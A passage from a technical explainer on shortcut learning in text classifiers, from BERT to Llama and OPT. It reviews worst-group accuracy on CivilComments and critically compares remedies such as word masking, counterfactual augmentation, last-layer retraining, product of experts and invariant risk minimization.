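Training time matters too. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The minority group is so small that progress on it barely changes average accuracy, so a developer who stops training when the average levels off will stop too early for these examples.

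### Average and worst-group accuracy

The CivilComments benchmark in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing models on data that differs from their training data, shows how average accuracy can hide low accuracy on some groups of comments. It has 450,000 online comments, labeled for toxicity and for mentions of eight identities, such as female, Muslim and Black. The training and test comments come from different articles but have similar mixtures of identities and labels. The benchmark reports accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each identity. The resulting 16 groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities.

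With standard training, DistilBERT had an average accuracy of 92.2 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0 per cent. Its accuracy would be 56 per cent on a website whose comments all belonged to the worst group, by the weighted average given at the start.

Label imbalance explains a good part of the gap, so identity terms are not the only cause. Toxic comments are a minority of the data, and the model often missed them. One of its weakest groups was toxic comments mentioning religions other than Christianity and Islam, at 57.4 per cent. If the model treated every identity term as a sign of toxicity, it should have done well on that group. Sampling toxic and harmless comments equally, without regard to identity, raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2 per cent.

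When the labels are balanced in a similar way, the results look more like an effect of identity terms. The model correctly classified 92.6 per cent of harmless comments that mention Christians and 90.0 per cent of those that mention women, but only 76.0, 73.4 and 72.2 per cent of those about LGBTQ, White and Black people. *WILDS* warns that people may disagree more about the labels for some groups. Changing only the identity term in the same comments would separate these explanations.

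All these accuracy figures are dated, since they come from models and experiments from 2020 or earlier. More recent work supports the general explanation for at least some fine-tuned classifiers. In 2026, *UNMASK* used edits to show that BERT still relied on word overlap and negation, whereas RoBERTa relied on none of the contradiction cues, such as negation. But both are older models that were retrained, so the result doesn't show how strongly newer models rely on cues.

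Researchers also still use CivilComments, which is the only text dataset among the four benchmarks in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026). But results from different papers aren't always comparable. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) tests a classifier that uses n-gram features and reports its lowest accuracy across the 16 groups. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) includes an experiment with only four groups, because it records whether a comment mentions any of the identities but not which one. Harmless comments about Christians and about Black people then fall into the same group, so good results on the first can hide poor results on the second.

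## Does removing the cues make a classifier more robust?

Removing a spurious cue usually makes a classifier more accurate on the minority group and less accurate on the majority group, so whether it helps overall depends on the proportion of new texts in each group. Most remedies also require information or data that a developer may not have, such as a list of the spurious words or a second collection of texts in which the cue is weaker.

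### Deleting words from the vocabulary

A bag-of-words model can only use the words in its vocabulary, so a developer can delete "Spielberg" and refit the other weights. Wang and Culotta did this with their ranked list of suspicious words, starting with the most likely to be spurious. As they deleted more words, AUC on the minority group rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and up to 30 points for Kindle reviews, then levelled off. AUC on the majority group fell by about 20 points in both collections.

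For film reviews, this order of deletion worked much better than a random one, so the gain didn't come just from a smaller vocabulary. Wang and Culotta also tried keeping only the words in a sentiment dictionary of about 7,800 entries, which requires no labelled examples of spurious words. This generally did worse than their own method. The dictionary lacked some genuine cues, such as "typo", which is a complaint in an e-book review but not an obvious sentiment word.

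Another option is to keep the word and discard examples from the larger group until the two groups are equal. If "Spielberg" occurs in 20 positive sentences and 2 negative ones, a developer would keep 2 of each. This also requires knowing which words are spurious, and here it discards 18 of the 22 sentences.

### Masking words in BERT

A developer can hide the word "Spielberg" from BERT, though the model has no single weight for it to delete. Wang and colleagues masked the shortcuts that their annotators had confirmed. They tried masking them in the training data alone, in the test data alone, and in both. Masking only the test data avoids retraining the model. The table shows the accuracy of models trained on one kind of review and tested on another.

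| Training → test | No masking | Test only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films → kitchen goods | 87.43 | 87.50 | 87.72 | 87.76 |
| Films → electronics | 84.30 | 83.96 | 84.13 | 83.74 |
| Kitchen goods → films | 71.45 | 71.56 | 72.82 | 72.82 |
| Kitchen goods → electronics | 98.22 | 98.07 | 98.60 | 98.62 |
| Electronics → films | 73.05 | 72.94 | 74.08 | 74.08 |
| Electronics → kitchen goods | 98.79 | 98.77 | 98.79 | 98.80 |

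Masking words in training improved four of the six results, and the average gain over all six was about half a point. Masking only at test time slightly lowered four of the six. The largest gain came when a model trained on reviews of kitchen goods was tested on film reviews. The masked words included brand names such as "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex", which film critics hardly ever mention. Masking them could still help, because the model then had to learn more from words such as "great" and "terrible", which critics do use.

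But these gains are small. Every film-review accuracy in the table is consistent with a test set of 872 sentences, the size of SST-2's validation set. If that is the test set, the gain of 1.37 points means 12 more sentences classified correctly, and the gain of 1.03 means 9 more. Wang and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, and retraining alone could easily change that many predictions.

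Masking in training raised the kitchen model's accuracy from 0.0 to 0.24 on reviews that contain shortcuts and that the original model had misclassified. The 0.24 must be a fraction, although the other figures in the same table are percentages, such as 99.15. The kitchen test set apparently had 10,000 reviews, and the original model was right on 99.15 per cent of those with shortcuts, so it made at most 85 errors on them. Correcting just one would raise accuracy above 1 per cent. The new model therefore corrected 24 per cent of the errors, or about 20 reviews at most.

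Even this result is weak evidence of robustness. The original model scores zero on these reviews by definition, so no other model could score lower. On all the reviews with shortcuts, accuracy was 99.15 per cent both before and after retraining, so the retrained model must have made about as many new errors as it corrected.

#### The gender gap in occupations

Wang and colleagues found their largest effect in a different task, in which BERT classifies the subject of a biography as a surgeon or another kind of physician. The dataset's makers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians, so words such as "she" and "his" were strong cues. The table shows the results after Wang and colleagues masked the shortcuts.

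| Masking | Men | Women | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.02 | 99.50 | 5.48 | 97.46 |
| Test only | 92.28 | 96.36 | 4.08 | 94.84 |
| Training only | 93.26 | 92.40 | 0.86 | 92.66 |
| Both | 94.46 | 99.06 | 4.60 | 97.34 |

Wang and colleagues say that masking makes the model fairer, and masking in training did narrow the accuracy gap between women and men from 5.48 to 0.86 points. But the gap narrowed because accuracy fell by 7 points for women and only slightly for men.

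The last two rows presumably come from the same retrained model, since they differ only in whether the test biographies contain the gendered words. Masking those words at test time restored overall accuracy to 97.34 per cent, but it also restored most of the gap. The narrow gap seems to result from giving the model words it hadn't seen during fine-tuning, rather than from teaching it to ignore gender. When the words were masked during both fine-tuning and testing, the model could still infer gender from first names or from words such as "mother".

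#### Why removal can hurt

The results for deletion and masking fit both parts of the warning in the title of Khani and Liang (2021), *Removing Spurious Features Can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. One reason is that the model loses a cue that is still useful while the correlation holds.

Removing a cue can also fail because other words often substitute for it. If a developer deletes "Spielberg", a film-review classifier can give more weight to "Jurassic" or "Indiana", which occur in many of the same reviews. Part of the spurious correlation then remains, in words that are rarer and harder to find. Deleting the name can also remove meaning from the few sentences in which it matters, such as "he's no Spielberg".

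Deleting a cue from the model's internal vectors can hurt performance even more. *UNMASK* tests LEACE, a method that finds and removes the directions in a model's vectors that encode a pattern. LEACE lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy on MultiNLI by about 15 points. Negation and word overlap are useful for inference even though neither determines the label, so erasing them probably removed information the model needed.

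### Adding edited examples

Counterfactual augmentation leaves the original examples unchanged and adds edited copies with the opposite label. Adding reviews rewritten this way made Kaushik and colleagues' models more accurate on other datasets. Nobody has to identify the spurious words in advance, but people have to rewrite every review by hand.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2022) investigates the limits of this remedy. One limit is that the edited pairs neutralize whatever the workers don't change, which can include genuine cues as well as names. Suppose a worker reverses the verdict of a review containing "moving and beautifully shot" by changing "moving" to "dull". The word "beautifully" now occurs once with each label. If workers often leave it unchanged, a model learns that it carries no information, although it is genuine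 praise.

The remedy works best if different workers edit different parts of a review. If they all use the same few adjectives, the model learns to rely on them and does worse on reviews that express an opinion in other ways.

### Staying close to the pretrained model

Chew and colleagues found that fine-tuning on biased reviews moved "movie" and "book" towards words of criticism and praise. Their remedy is to limit how far fine-tuning can change the model. It needs no list of spurious words and no unbiased data, only the assumption that the pretrained model hasn't already learned the same association. They tested four versions:

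- *Frozen model*: train only the final classification layer.
- *Constrained outputs*: penalize changes in the vector that the model computes for each token.
- *Constrained parameters*: add the penalty Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)², where θᵢ⁰ is a parameter's value before fine-tuning.
- *Prompt tuning*: freeze the model, but train some additional vectors that it processes along with the text.

The experiments used the Amazon reviews with the planted cues "book" and "movie", and Jigsaw comments in which every training example with "people" was toxic. *Biased accuracy* is accuracy on test data with the same planted correlation. *Robust accuracy* is accuracy on unfiltered test examples that contain at least one of the planted words.

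| Method | Amazon biased | Amazon robust | Jigsaw biased | Jigsaw robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7 | 53.3 | 86.5 | 50.3 |
| Frozen model | 89.5 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 70.3 |
| Constrained outputs | 92.9 | 85.7 | 78.9 | 73.4 |
| Constrained parameters | 95.3 | 91.3 | 84.8 | 80.9 |
| Prompt tuning | 94.2 | 92.9 | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Trained on unfiltered data | 94.8 | 95.6 | 85.2 | 82.2 |

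Constraining the parameters raised robust accuracy on Amazon reviews by 38 points and lowered biased accuracy by only 0.4 points, one of the best trade-offs among these remedies. On Jigsaw, the constrained model came within 1.3 points of a model trained on unfiltered data. Prompt tuning did slightly better on Amazon, but it took 100 passes through the training data instead of 6.

However, the results only partly support Chew and colleagues' explanation that the problem comes mainly from changes in a word's neighbours. A frozen model keeps the same neighbours, so its spurious score is zero, yet it had the lowest robust accuracy of the four versions. Constraining the outputs gave "movie" a lower spurious score than constraining the parameters did (2.28 against 4.83), but worse robust accuracy. Keeping the neighbours in place seems to help, but the final layer can still learn to associate the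 vector for "movie" with complaints.

Planted cues are also an especially favourable test of the remedy that keeps a classifier close to its pretrained model. Pretraining would not have linked "movie" with complaints, so staying close to the pretrained model was a good way to avoid that association. But pretraining may already have linked "Spielberg" with admiration, and the remedy would then preserve the link. Chew and colleagues tested the remedies only on the planted words.

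### Switching off attention heads

Eshuijs and colleagues intervene after training. They find the attention heads through which actors' names influence GPT-2's answer and disable only those heads. They report that this greatly reduces the effect of the names and otherwise has little effect on classification.

This remedy requires examples of the shortcut to find the heads, but not a new training set. Its main weakness is that names, especially rare ones, also influence the answer through other parts of the model. Switching off enough components to remove a rare name's effect would probably damage other predictions.

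### Retraining the last layer

A fine-tuned model may represent both the name and the opinion well but give the name too much weight in its last layer. Retraining only that layer may then be enough. This method, called *deep feature reweighting*, keeps the earlier layers fixed and fits a new logistic regression to their output on a balanced set of examples.

For "Spielberg", the balanced set would have equal numbers of positive and negative sentences with the name, and equal numbers without it. The name would then be uncorrelated with the label, so giving it weight would not help the new layer predict the label. But the developer has to know the cue to build this set, and the smallest group limits its size. If only 2 negative sentences mention Spielberg, four equal groups would contain only 8 sentences.

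*UNMASK* uses its executable patterns to form groups, so it doesn't need hand-labelled ones. It runs each pattern on the training data, forms equal-sized groups by label and whether the pattern is present, and pools the groups for all the patterns. On CivilComments, the new last layer raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 58.97 to 71.84 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 92.59 to 90.99. For RoBERTa, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.66 to 72.12.

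An earlier study reached 70.1 per cent worst-group accuracy with groups labelled by people. Automatic patterns therefore seem to be an adequate substitute for those labels, although the two results come from separate experiments. Simpler ways of finding the patterns gave smaller gains. When the same procedure used the ten single words most strongly correlated with the label, all of them insults, worst-group accuracy was 64.80 per cent and varied by several points between training runs.

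*UNMASK* also reports a benefit from using only the patterns that the model had been shown to rely on. Leaving out the one pattern that failed the stricter test raised BERT's score from 70.67 to 71.84. This gain is smaller than the typical difference between runs (1.94 points), and RoBERTa showed no consistent benefit, so the result is weak evidence that the stricter test improves the remedy.

Retraining the last layer on balanced data isn't always enough. Chew and colleagues tried it on their Amazon reviews, with a model they had first fine-tuned on the biased data. Even with a full-sized unbiased set, robust accuracy reached only 88.9 per cent, compared with 91.3 per cent when they constrained the model's parameters and used no unbiased data. This suggests that biased fine-tuning had partly merged the cue with genuine sentiment in the model's vectors, and that a new last layer couldn't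 completely separate them.

### Training against a model that knows only the cues

A *product of experts* changes the training of the whole model. A small second model learns to predict the label from the spurious patterns alone. During training, the procedure multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to one. At test time, only the main model predicts the label.

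Take a simplified task with two labels, and suppose that 90 of 100 training pairs with "never" are contradictions. The small model gives each of them a 90 per cent chance of being a contradiction. If the main model starts at 50 per cent, the combined probability is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

Each training example pushes the main model's score by an amount proportional to the error in this probability. The error is 0.1 for each of the 90 contradictions and 0.9 for each of the 10 exceptions. The pushes total 9 in each direction, so they cancel out and the main model does not learn to treat "never" as a sign of contradiction. In ordinary training, each error would be 0.5, and the pushes would total 45 toward contradiction and 5 against it.

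*UNMASK* tests a version that also gives more weight to examples from small groups. BERT's accuracy on HANS, the word-overlap test, rose by 12.58 points to 64.99 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs stayed within 1.2 points of the original. RoBERTa started higher on HANS, at 74.48 per cent, and gained 4.08 points.

These are real gains, but BERT's score is only 15 points above guessing and far below what McCoy and colleagues achieved by adding training pairs built like the test. The gain also didn't carry over to SNLI, where BERT scored 80.09 per cent with ordinary training and 80.04 with this method. A remedy for word overlap helps on a test where word overlap is misleading, but it probably won't improve inference in general.

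#### The best method depends on the task

Retraining the last layer gave the best result on CivilComments but was no better than ordinary training on the inference tests. It lowered BERT's score on MultiNLI by 3.4 points. The product of experts with group weights did best on HANS, but reached 64.66 per cent for BERT's worst group on CivilComments, about 7 points below last-layer retraining.

*UNMASK* attributes this to the kind of cue. An identity term is a fairly simple feature, and a new last layer can give it less weight. Word overlap depends on how two sentences relate, and its effect is spread over three labels. If BERT's vectors don't represent the grammatical relation clearly enough, a new last layer can't recover it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it separately from the other differences between the two datasets.

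Even on CivilComments, the ranking depends on which errors matter. With the ordinary product of experts, *UNMASK*'s patterns led to lower worst-group accuracy than the list of insults (65.96 against 69.34 per cent). For all eight identity groups, the model trained with *UNMASK*'s patterns was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones. A site that mainly wants to stop deleting harmless comments might prefer it, despite the lower score.

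Other methods infer the groups from a model's mistakes. One of them, JTT, trains a model normally, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong. It needs no list of cues, but the first model must make enough mistakes. *UNMASK* leaves JTT out of the CivilComments comparison because BERT got only about 3 per cent of the examples wrong.

There may also be no spurious cues to remove. *UNMASK*'s patterns for IMDb were ordinary sentiment words, and accuracy went from 92.07 per cent to 91.85 after retraining the last layer and to 92.04 with the product of experts.

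### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) also works without a list of words. It needs training data from at least two *environments*, which are sources or mixtures in which the spurious cue has different strengths. The aim is to find a representation of the text for which the same final classifier is the best possible one in every environment. Solving that problem exactly is impractical, so researchers usually minimize

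Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ is the model, which gives each text a score, and Rₑ is its average loss in environment e. The number w multiplies all the scores and stays fixed at 1. The derivative shows whether scaling every score up or down would reduce the loss in that environment. If it would, the model doesn't fit that environment as well as it could, and the squared derivative, weighted by λ, adds a penalty.

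Suppose every review in two equally large sets names Spielberg, and his name is the only cue. In one set, 90 per cent of the reviews are positive, so the best weight for the name is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20. In the other, 70 per cent are positive, so the best weight is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Ordinary training on both sets gives a weight of 1.39, which is too low for the first and too high for the second. The weight that minimizes the formula is about 1.1 when λ = 10 and almost zero when λ = 100.

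If "wonderful" is instead the only cue and has the same 90 per cent share in both sets, its best weight is 2.20 in each. The derivative at that weight is then zero in both sets, so IRM can keep the full weight without a penalty. IRM can therefore distinguish the two words without using their meanings, but it would also keep "Spielberg" if that word's share were the same in both sets.

#### Reversed cues

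Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, compared IRM with ordinary training on three tasks: judging whether book reviews are helpful, sorting news by topic, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. For each task, they created a cue in three ways: through the label itself, a common cause, and the selection of examples. They trained only a linear layer on the output of a frozen DistilBERT.

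In one experiment, researchers inserted "pine" or "ash" before common words such as "the" and "of" in plot descriptions. The inserted word matched the genre 70 per cent of the time in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other. In the test data, it always indicated the wrong genre. Ordinary training scored 14.7 per cent on this test, and invariant risk minimization (IRM) scored 72.8 per cent. On data with the original correlation, IRM lost only 2.2 points.

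Across all nine combinations of task and cue, IRM gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points when the cue reversed and lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points when it didn't. IRM can't work without some difference between the environments, but a small one was often enough, although a larger one tended to help.

The improvement may be smaller in practice. Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ = 100 by comparing accuracy on the reversed test data, which a developer wouldn't have. In the experiments with inserted words matched to the label, they also changed 20 per cent of the training labels at random, which makes genuine cues less reliable and the inserted words more predictive by comparison. When they left the news labels unchanged in their search over settings, ordinary training scored 80.7 per cent on the reversed test and IRM with λ = 100 scored 73.3 per cent.

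The same search contradicts part of the main result. For cues that arose from a common cause, ordinary training did better than IRM at every penalty strength and noise level, in all three tasks. But Grunenwald and colleagues write that IRM consistently did better in this search. They don't explain the discrepancy, so the main result for common causes needs checking. This matters for "Spielberg", whose correlation with praise probably has a common cause too.

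#### Gender and actors' names

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a cue they hadn't inserted, the link between gender and occupation in a large collection of biographies. They paired an occupation whose biographies are mostly of men with one whose biographies are mostly of women. The more common gender made up 99 per cent of each occupation's biographies in one environment and 80 per cent in the other. Everyone in the test set had the less common gender for their occupation.

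Average accuracy over ten pairs of occupations rose from 43.35 to 78.78 per cent. The gain was larger for similar occupations, such as physician and nurse, than for dissimilar ones, such as rapper and nurse, where the rest of the biography already makes the answer fairly clear. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4 to 47.1 per cent, which is still no better than guessing. These experiments used λ = 1,000 and changed a quarter of the training labels at random, so they too were far from ordinary training conditions.

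The results for actors' names are less encouraging. In the ActorCorr film reviews, Morgan Freeman's name was inserted as a sign of praise and Adam Sandler's as a sign of criticism in 5 per cent of training reviews. The names always matched the label in one environment and 85 per cent of the time in the other. In the table, overall accuracy covers reviews with original, helpful and misleading names. The last two columns show how many points of accuracy the model lost when a misleading name was inserted.

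| Training | Overall accuracy | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9 | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRM, λ = 50 | 73.2 | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| IRM, λ = 75 | 72.6 | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4 | 14.8 | −5.1 |

The mild penalty raised overall accuracy by 0.6 points, which is within the variation between training runs. The strongest penalty lowered overall accuracy by 3.5 points but raised accuracy on reviews with misleading names from 57.4 to 67.1 per cent. Overall accuracy understates this benefit because the test also includes reviews with helpful names, which ordinarily trained classifiers handle very well.

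The strongest penalty, λ = 100, left the model more sensitive to the actors' names than λ = 75 did. Ignoring signs, the average effect of the names was about 10 points with λ = 100 and about 6 with λ = 75. The strongest penalty still has the best ACAC, the average of the last two columns, at 4.9, because the two names' effects have opposite signs and partly cancel. Freeman's name kept some of its effect, while the negative number for Sandler means that his name now made the model *more* likely to classify positive reviews correctly, although training had linked him with criticism. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that DistilBERT may have represented the two actors differently before the last layer was trained.

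With the names inserted into 25 per cent of the reviews, λ = 50 gave a better compromise. Overall accuracy rose from 71.7 to 72.8 per cent, and ACAC fell from 29.1 to 11.5. So the right penalty depends on how common the cue is, and a developer who hasn't identified the cue can't easily know that.

#### Frozen models and natural environments

Freezing DistilBERT makes the comparison fair because both methods train the same layer, but most developers fine-tune the whole model. If a large model memorizes the exceptions to a cue, its loss is close to zero in every environment, and so is the derivative in the penalty. The model could then satisfy IRM's objective and still use names on new reviews. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that IRM may behave differently in such models and leave full fine-tuning to later work.

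Earlier results for IRM were mixed. Grunenwald and colleagues cite the *WILDS* benchmark, where IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training. They also cite a 2021 study of MultiNLI by Dranker, He and Belinkov, in which IRM helped little when the environments were the dataset's natural genres, such as fiction and telephone conversations. It did better when the researchers built the environments so that a known bias was more common in one than in the other.

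Splitting film reviews by website may not help with "Spielberg", because critics on different sites probably like the same films. Splitting by year could work if some of the years include his less successful films. But a developer who chooses the split for that reason already suspects the name, and could test it directly by swapping in another name.

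## Do large language models still rely on word cues?

In tests, large language models still rely on word cues, although after fine-tuning they usually do so less than BERT. The newest tests cover models with up to 32 billion parameters, and none includes the frontier models of 2025 or 2026.

How a cue gets in depends on how a developer uses the model:

- *Fine-tuning*: the model can learn "Spielberg" from the labels of its training reviews, just as BERT can.
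- *Few-shot prompting*: the developer puts a few labelled reviews in the prompt and leaves the model's parameters alone. If both positive examples name Spielberg, his name can act as a cue for as long as that prompt is in use.
- *Zero-shot prompting*: the developer only gives instructions, such as "Is this review positive or negative?"

A large language model that classifies reviews from instructions alone has no task training set in which "Spielberg" could occur mostly with praise. But its pretraining data includes a lot of text about films, and much of that text is probably favorable to him. The model may also have been trained on labelled reviews during instruction tuning. The developer can't count how often the name occurred with each label in all that text, so the practical test is to swap the name for another and see whether the answer changes.

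### Fine-tuned models

In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) compared BERT with three of Meta's Llama models after fine-tuning them on data with planted cues. They give "Spielberg" as an example of a single-word shortcut, but the word they tested was "honestly". They added it to none of the one-star Yelp reviews, a quarter of the two-star, half of the three-star, three-quarters of the four-star and all of the five-star reviews. If every rating is equally common, 70 per cent of the reviews with "honestly" have four or five stars. One test set kept this pattern and another reversed it.

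They divide shortcuts into three classes:

- *Occurrence* covers single words, groups of synonyms ("to be honest", "frankly speaking") and categories of words. For the last of these, they added a sentence saying that the reviewer wrote the review in a certain country or city. Countries went with high ratings, and the test used places that hadn't appeared in training.
- *Style* covers formal or casual language and imitations of Shakespeare or Hemingway. A larger Llama model rewrote the texts.
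- *Concept* covers the subjects that a text discusses. The task was to predict how a reviewer rated the feel of a beer in the mouth, and the text also described its aroma or appearance. In one version, the opinion of the aroma matched the rating to be predicted.

The table shows how many points of macro F1 each model lost when the cue reversed. Macro F1 combines precision with the share of a label's examples that the model finds into a score from 0 to 100, then averages the scores over all labels. The "Emotions" dataset contains texts labelled neutral, amusement, joy or excitement.

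| Cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, "honestly" | 31.0 | 4.2 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| Yelp, country or city | 33.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| Yelp, formal or casual | 21.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 25.1 |
| Emotions, "honestly" | 48.1 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 22.9 |
| Emotions, country or city | 42.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Emotions, author's style | 45.1 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 36.7 |
| Beer, opinion of the aroma | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |

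Across all the cues, the Llama models' scores fell less than BERT's in 33 of 36 comparisons. The most striking exception is the 13-billion-parameter model on Yelp, whose score fell from 72.3 to 16.1 because of one word. Zhou and colleagues don't mark this drop as statistically significant, perhaps because the training runs differed widely. The same model's score fell less than those of the other two Llamas when "honestly" was a cue for emotions.

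Zhou and colleagues conclude that a larger model isn't necessarily more robust, and the table supports that, though the results are too erratic to show that larger models are worse. The kind of cue seems to matter more than the model's size. The Llama models were barely affected by the sentence about a country or city, which is separate from the review and plainly irrelevant to it, but they lost over 30 points on emotions when the author-style cue was reversed.

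The same contrast appeared in one of three methods designed to resist shortcuts. This method, A2R, first selects the sentences that seem to justify the label. On Yelp, the sentence about a place lowered its score by only 0.4 points, probably because A2R could leave that sentence out. Formal and casual language lowered its score by 32 points, more than BERT lost, and there was no single sentence to leave out. The name "Spielberg" is usually in the sentence that contains the opinion, so selecting sentences wouldn't remove it either.

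#### Fine-tuned models and probes

A developer can also build a classifier from a large model without changing it, by training a *linear probe*, a simple linear classifier that uses the model's internal vectors for a text as input. The feature-strength experiments, which tested which of two co-occurring features a model learns, also compared linear probes with fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B.

With probes, strength scores predicted the winner for 96.5 per cent of pairs, slightly more than with fine-tuning. But a strong feature for a probe wasn't always a strong one for a fine-tuned model, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.63. Planted words were one source of disagreement. For example, inserting "walnut" once into each text of a class barely changed the average of the text's vectors, which is what the probe used. Fine-tuned models responded to such words much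 more than the small change in the average would suggest.

The researchers couldn't establish why. They guess that fine-tuning uses attention, which can pick out one word from a long passage, as the GPT-2 heads that responded to actors' names did. If so, a probe on averaged vectors might miss "Spielberg" in a long review while a fine-tuned model relies on it.

Fine-tuned models were also easier to steer than the probes. The researchers named the intended feature in the training prompt, for example telling the model to classify texts by how many specific figures they contain and ignore everything else. This moved most fine-tuned models towards the named feature but hardly affected the probes. A developer with biased film reviews could likewise tell the model to judge only the reviewer's opinion. This would take little effort, but the experiments didn't test it on names.

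Fine-tuning produced a similar ranking of features in other models, including Qwen3-32B, which is almost twenty times as large as the small model and had a rank correlation of 0.82 with it. The ranking changed somewhat with size, and in Qwen3.6-27B, whether a text gave harmful advice became a stronger feature relative to superficial ones. These experiments show which of two features a model relies on when the training data can't separate them, but not how often that happens in real datasets, which usually include some examples with one feature but not the other.

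#### Predicting the text from the label

Most classifiers estimate the probability of each label given the text. A *generative classifier* instead estimates the probability of the text given each label. If the labels are equally common, it chooses the label y with the highest P(text | y). Naive Bayes, which gave "Spielberg" its weight in the worked example, is a simple generative classifier, and a language model such as GPT-2 can do the same with whole sentences.

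In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, a workshop paper from Amazon, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) found that generative classifiers are prone to shortcuts. Some researchers had believed that these classifiers resist them, mainly because of experiments with images. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues first compared two small networks of nearly equal size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters) on artificial data in which a spurious feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time. The generative network had lower worst-group accuracy than the discriminative one, and more training data didn't fully solve the problem.

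In the text experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 rewrote SST-2 sentences in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English. In the most biased training set, 90 per cent of the positive sentences were in slang and 90 per cent of the negative ones were Shakespearean. In the test set, styles were assigned at random. Worst-group accuracy was about 27 per cent for BERT and close to zero for GPT-2 used as a generative classifier.

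Kasa and colleagues report an overall accuracy of about 90 per cent for both models. If the four combinations of style and sentiment are equally common in this test, that can't be the models' accuracy on it, because a model that gets one combination entirely wrong can score at most 75 per cent. The figure may come from data with the original correlation.

The generative model does badly because it has to assign a probability to every word. Suppose a favourable review is in Shakespearean English, and nearly all the favourable training reviews were in slang. Then "doth", "'tis" and "hark" make the text less probable under the positive label, and one or two words of praise can't make up for them. A classifier that only has to predict the label can give such words little weight.

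GPT-2 did better when it read the text first and then predicted the label as the next word. On CivilComments, two sizes of this version reached a worst-group accuracy of 52.9 and 54.0 per cent, while the smallest purely generative model scored zero. People usually prompt chat models in the same order, so the study gives little reason to expect chat models to be especially vulnerable. GPT-2 is also much smaller than current models, and the text experiments used a single random seed.

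### Labelled examples in the prompt

A model can pick up a cue from a prompt with only four examples. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, showed this with GPT-2 and with OPT, a family of language models from Meta. They added a *trigger* to the end of every prompt example with one of the labels. It was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same trigger to test texts with the other label. (The paper gives the common word as "water" in one place and "movie" in another.)

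For OPT, the accuracy and the losses in percentage points were:

| Model | SST-2, no trigger | Loss with word | Loss with sentence | Loss with sentence, product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 90.1% | 5.8 | 21.8 | 49.8 |
| OPT 2.7B | 86.1% | 0.8 | 27.4 | 58.6 |
| OPT 6.7B | 93.5% | 8.5 | 23.6 | 49.2 |
| OPT 13B | 96.0% | 20.6 | 33.7 | 34.6 |

Tang and colleagues found large losses in accuracy when the trigger was in both the prompt and the test texts. When it was in only one of them, accuracy changed by a few points. This difference is good evidence that the models had learned to associate the trigger with a label.

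If a prompt has two positive and two negative examples, and only the positive ones end in a certain word, the examples fit both the rule that texts ending in that word are positive and the rule that favourable texts are positive. The examples alone can't show which rule the user means, but a person would have little trouble choosing the second because the labels are named "positive" and "negative".

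Tang and colleagues also report that larger models rely on triggers more. The largest OPT model's performance did fall the most on SST-2, but it fell the least on product reviews when the trigger sentence was added. The comparison between two sizes of GPT-2 is even weaker evidence, because the smaller model was already guessing on SST-2, where it scored 50.2 per cent without any trigger.

Model size had the opposite effect in a task where models had to extract the director's name from a question about films. In the prompt examples, a marker surrounded the director's name, but in the test it surrounded an actor's name. When the marker was a word, the smallest OPT model lost 15.6 points and the largest lost 6.6. So the claim that larger models are "lazier" holds for some of the classification tests, but not in general.

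In a prompt with eight examples, a trigger in one of them lowered accuracy more than a trigger in four. Tang and colleagues think this shows that the models are very good at detecting possible shortcuts, but it is odd that more evidence for a shortcut would weaken its effect. Adding more examples to the prompt generally reduced the losses, but choosing the examples that gave the best accuracy on ordinary reviews didn't help.

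These results are dated, since GPT-2 and OPT came out before chat models and were not trained to follow instructions. The feature-strength experiments include a small update with Qwen3-1.7B. Examples in the prompt favoured roughly the same features as fine-tuning did, but the effects were about a sixth as large, and the model could barely do the task this way. A larger recent model would be a better test.

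The cue is easier to find in this setting than in a training set of 67,349 sentences, which is too large for anyone to check by hand. A developer can read all eight examples, see that every positive one mentions Spielberg, and replace two of them.

### Instructions alone

In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested whether a patient's gender affects diagnoses for which it should be irrelevant. They gave Llama 3.1 8B hospital discharge summaries and asked whether the patient had each of 16 conditions, with no labelled examples in the prompt. They asked every question twice, once for a male patient and once for a female one.

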